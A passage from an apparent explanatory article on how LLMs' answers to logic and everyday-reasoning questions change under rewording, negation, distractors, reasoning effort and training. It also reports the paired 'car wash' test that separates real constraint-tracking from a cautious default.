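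The choice of relation also matters. When the same problems used "left" and "right", GPT-4.1's accuracy on the original wording fell from 93.1% to 70.9%. It answered "yes" to 78% of these questions, although "yes" was correct for only half. Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy rose from 81.4% to 86.2%.

In a separate test with up to 256 people, the researchers added distractors about people outside the line. When there were as many distractors as needed premises, agreement between the two wordings fell from 93.2% to 89.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 75.2% to 69.6% for Qwen3.5-27B. GPT-5-mini's total score hardly changed, but 14.8% of its answers went from right to wrong and 14.6% from wrong to right. The model also changed 21.1% of its answers when it received the same prompt twice, so the distractors may not account for all of these changes. Because the distractors never mention anyone in the line, the shortcut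 still works, and the test doesn't show whether a repeated name would mislead the model.

The last change was to use negation. "Nora is in front of Omar" could become "Nora is not behind Omar", which means the same because no two people share a place. Here are the shares of pairs in which the model gave the same answer to the original and the changed version:

| | Reworded with "behind" | Reworded with a negation | Same prompt repeated |
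|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 90.0% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 68.5% | 64.1% | 78.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 75.2% | 60.2% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 59.0% | 56.0% | 69.5% |

Negation lowered agreement in all four models, but only Qwen3.5-27B had a large drop, and its yes/no answers don't show why.

### More reasoning

Raising GPT-5.4's reasoning effort nearly solved the task for lines of up to 1,024 people:

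| Effort | Up to 1,024 people: original | Up to 1,024: reworded | 2,048 people: original | 2,048: reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1% | 82.6% | 67.0% | 67.5% |
| Low | 97.7% | 96.9% | 64.5% | 53.0% |
| Medium | 99.4% | 98.8% | 85.0% | 61.5% |
| High | 99.9% | 99.4% | 94.0% | 65.0% |

The scores imply that, with 2,048 people and high effort, GPT-5.4 got both versions right in 126 of 200 pairs, only the original in 62, only the reworded version in 4, and neither in 8. Agreement was higher at low effort (82.5%, compared with 67.0% at high effort), but largely because both answers were wrong in about a third of the pairs.

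The collapse on reworded problems may be due to the change in rewording rather than the longer line. Problems with up to 1,024 people used the easier rewording that starts at the back. With 2,048 people, each premise had a 50% chance of being reworded, so the premise about the front person was reworded in about half the problems. A fair comparison would use the same kind of rewording at both lengths.

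With 2,048 people in the line and high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 wrote more than 15,000 reasoning tokens per problem on average. Looking up one premise doesn't require that many, so the model probably traced at least part of the line. Long reasoning can also reach the token limit before the model answers. With a limit of 24,000 tokens, Qwen3.5-27B got at least 99.6% of its finished answers right, but only 87.0% of all original problems and 79.1% of all reworded ones.

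Reasoning helps less evenly on a wider range of logic questions. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, wrote four variations of each of 350 questions and required a model to answer all five versions correctly. GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly but only 60.3% of the complete sets. High reasoning effort raised its score on complete sets to 85.4% but left GPT-5.4's unchanged at 86.6%. GPT-5.4 improved from 50% to 94% on sets with nested negations but fell from 92% to 20% on questions about "all" and "some", where it too often answered that the matter couldn't be determined.

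As in GSM-DC, counting five answers as a unit makes small weaknesses look large. Some variations are also harder problems, not just new wordings. One original says that if it is raining, the ground is wet. Its variation says that if the ground is not wet, it is not raining, so the solver has to reason backwards to reach the same answer. GPT-5.4-mini scored lowest on variations of this type (72.4%), compared with 84.6% on double negations and 98.7% on the passive voice.

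### Training on other relations

Jiang and Zhai also trained Qwen3.5-9B on ordering problems that never used "in front of" or "behind", then tested it on those words. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce correct answers, raised its accuracy to 100% on the relations used in training. Its accuracy on "in front of" and "behind" stayed between 54% and 57%, about the same as before training.

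Reinforcement learning transferred much better. The model gave four answers to each prompt, and training made the correct ones more likely. Accuracy on the new words rose from 55.6% to 81.2% in the original wording and from 53.3% to 75.1% in the other, which is close to the untrained 27-billion-parameter model's accuracy. Across 12 other relations that the model wasn't trained on, average accuracy on the original wording rose from 61.4% to 87.6%. A second training run gave similar accuracy. The two methods used different data and amounts of training, so this isn't a fair comparison.

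The reward was supposed to include a bonus for giving the same answer to different wordings, but the bonus had no effect. The training compared only the four answers to the same prompt, and with yes/no answers the bonus never changed which answers scored higher. The improvement therefore came from rewarding correct answers.

The trained model's answers still depended on wording. It gave the same answer to a repeated prompt 93.7% of the time, up from 64.8%, but it gave the same answer to both wordings only 73.3% of the time. With 256 or more people, its answers to the two wordings matched less often than they would by chance, given its preference for one answer. The training problems also asked about the ends of the line, so the model may have become better at using the shortcut without learning to follow the chain.

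### Right answers from a cautious default

A model can also answer correctly because it favors one kind of answer. In February 2026, social media users shared a question about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many chatbots answered "walk", although the car has to be there. Answering "drive" doesn't prove that a model accounted for this, because it may just favor driving as the safer choice.

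Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, separated these explanations with 100 pairs of everyday questions. In each pair, a small edit removes the hidden constraint and reverses the sensible choice. One pair replaces a couch, which is too heavy to carry, with a lamp. The test included only pairs for which human raters agreed on both answers. A model that always favors caution gets exactly one answer right in every pair. In Jiang and Zhai's pairs, the answer stays the same, so exposing such a habit requires an equal number of "yes" and "no" problems.

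These are the most common responses of five of the ten models:

| Number of pairs out of 100 | Right in both | Cautious in both | Misses the constraint in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88 | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81 | 19 | 0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66 | 19 | 14 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63 | 29 | 8 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 41 | 39 | 19 |

Claude Opus 4.6 got every question with a constraint right and would have ranked first on a test with only those questions, but it came fourth on the pairs. All ten models applied absent constraints more often than they missed real ones, doing so in 12% to 39% of their answers. The human raters did so in about 10% of theirs, but their ratings also decided which questions entered the test, so their error rate is lower than it would be on new questions.

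GPT-5.4 still has the original problem. On questions where an object has to be at the destination, it chose correctly only 47% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were always right. The models date from July 2026 or earlier.

Li and colleagues also varied the distance to the car wash for seven open models. Only GPT-OSS-120B recommended driving 100 metres. Its preference still shifted with distance much as it did for a trip to a coffee shop, where no car is needed. It answered correctly because it had only a weak preference for walking in the first place.

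Proposed fixes also need paired scoring. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on the car-wash question from 0% to 85% with a prompt that made it state the task before answering. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that the same method scored 100% on Sonnet 4.6 by itself but between 0% and 30% inside a longer prompt. Both papers used only the version in which driving is right, so a prompt that made the model always say "drive" would have looked equally good. Li and colleagues tried three other prompts on four models, and only one of the 12 combinations clearly improved the paired score, by just 4 points.

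Graders can make the same mistake as the models. Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the constraint from the original question and had it mark answers. When the constraint no longer applied, the model marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong. When given only the question, the correct answer and the response, it made no mistakes.

The car-wash question doesn't test premise selection, because a model has to supply the needed fact from general knowledge, whereas the text gives everything needed to order Nora and Raj. In another version of their test, Li and colleagues stated the missing fact, for instance that the couch is far too heavy to carry. Llama 4 Scout's accuracy on the questions with a constraint rose from 80% to 97%, and GPT-OSS-120B's rose from 87% to 98%. An irrelevant clause of similar length, about the couch's gray cover, made almost no difference. These models could usually use the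 relevant fact once it was in the text, so most of their missed constraints came from failing to supply it.
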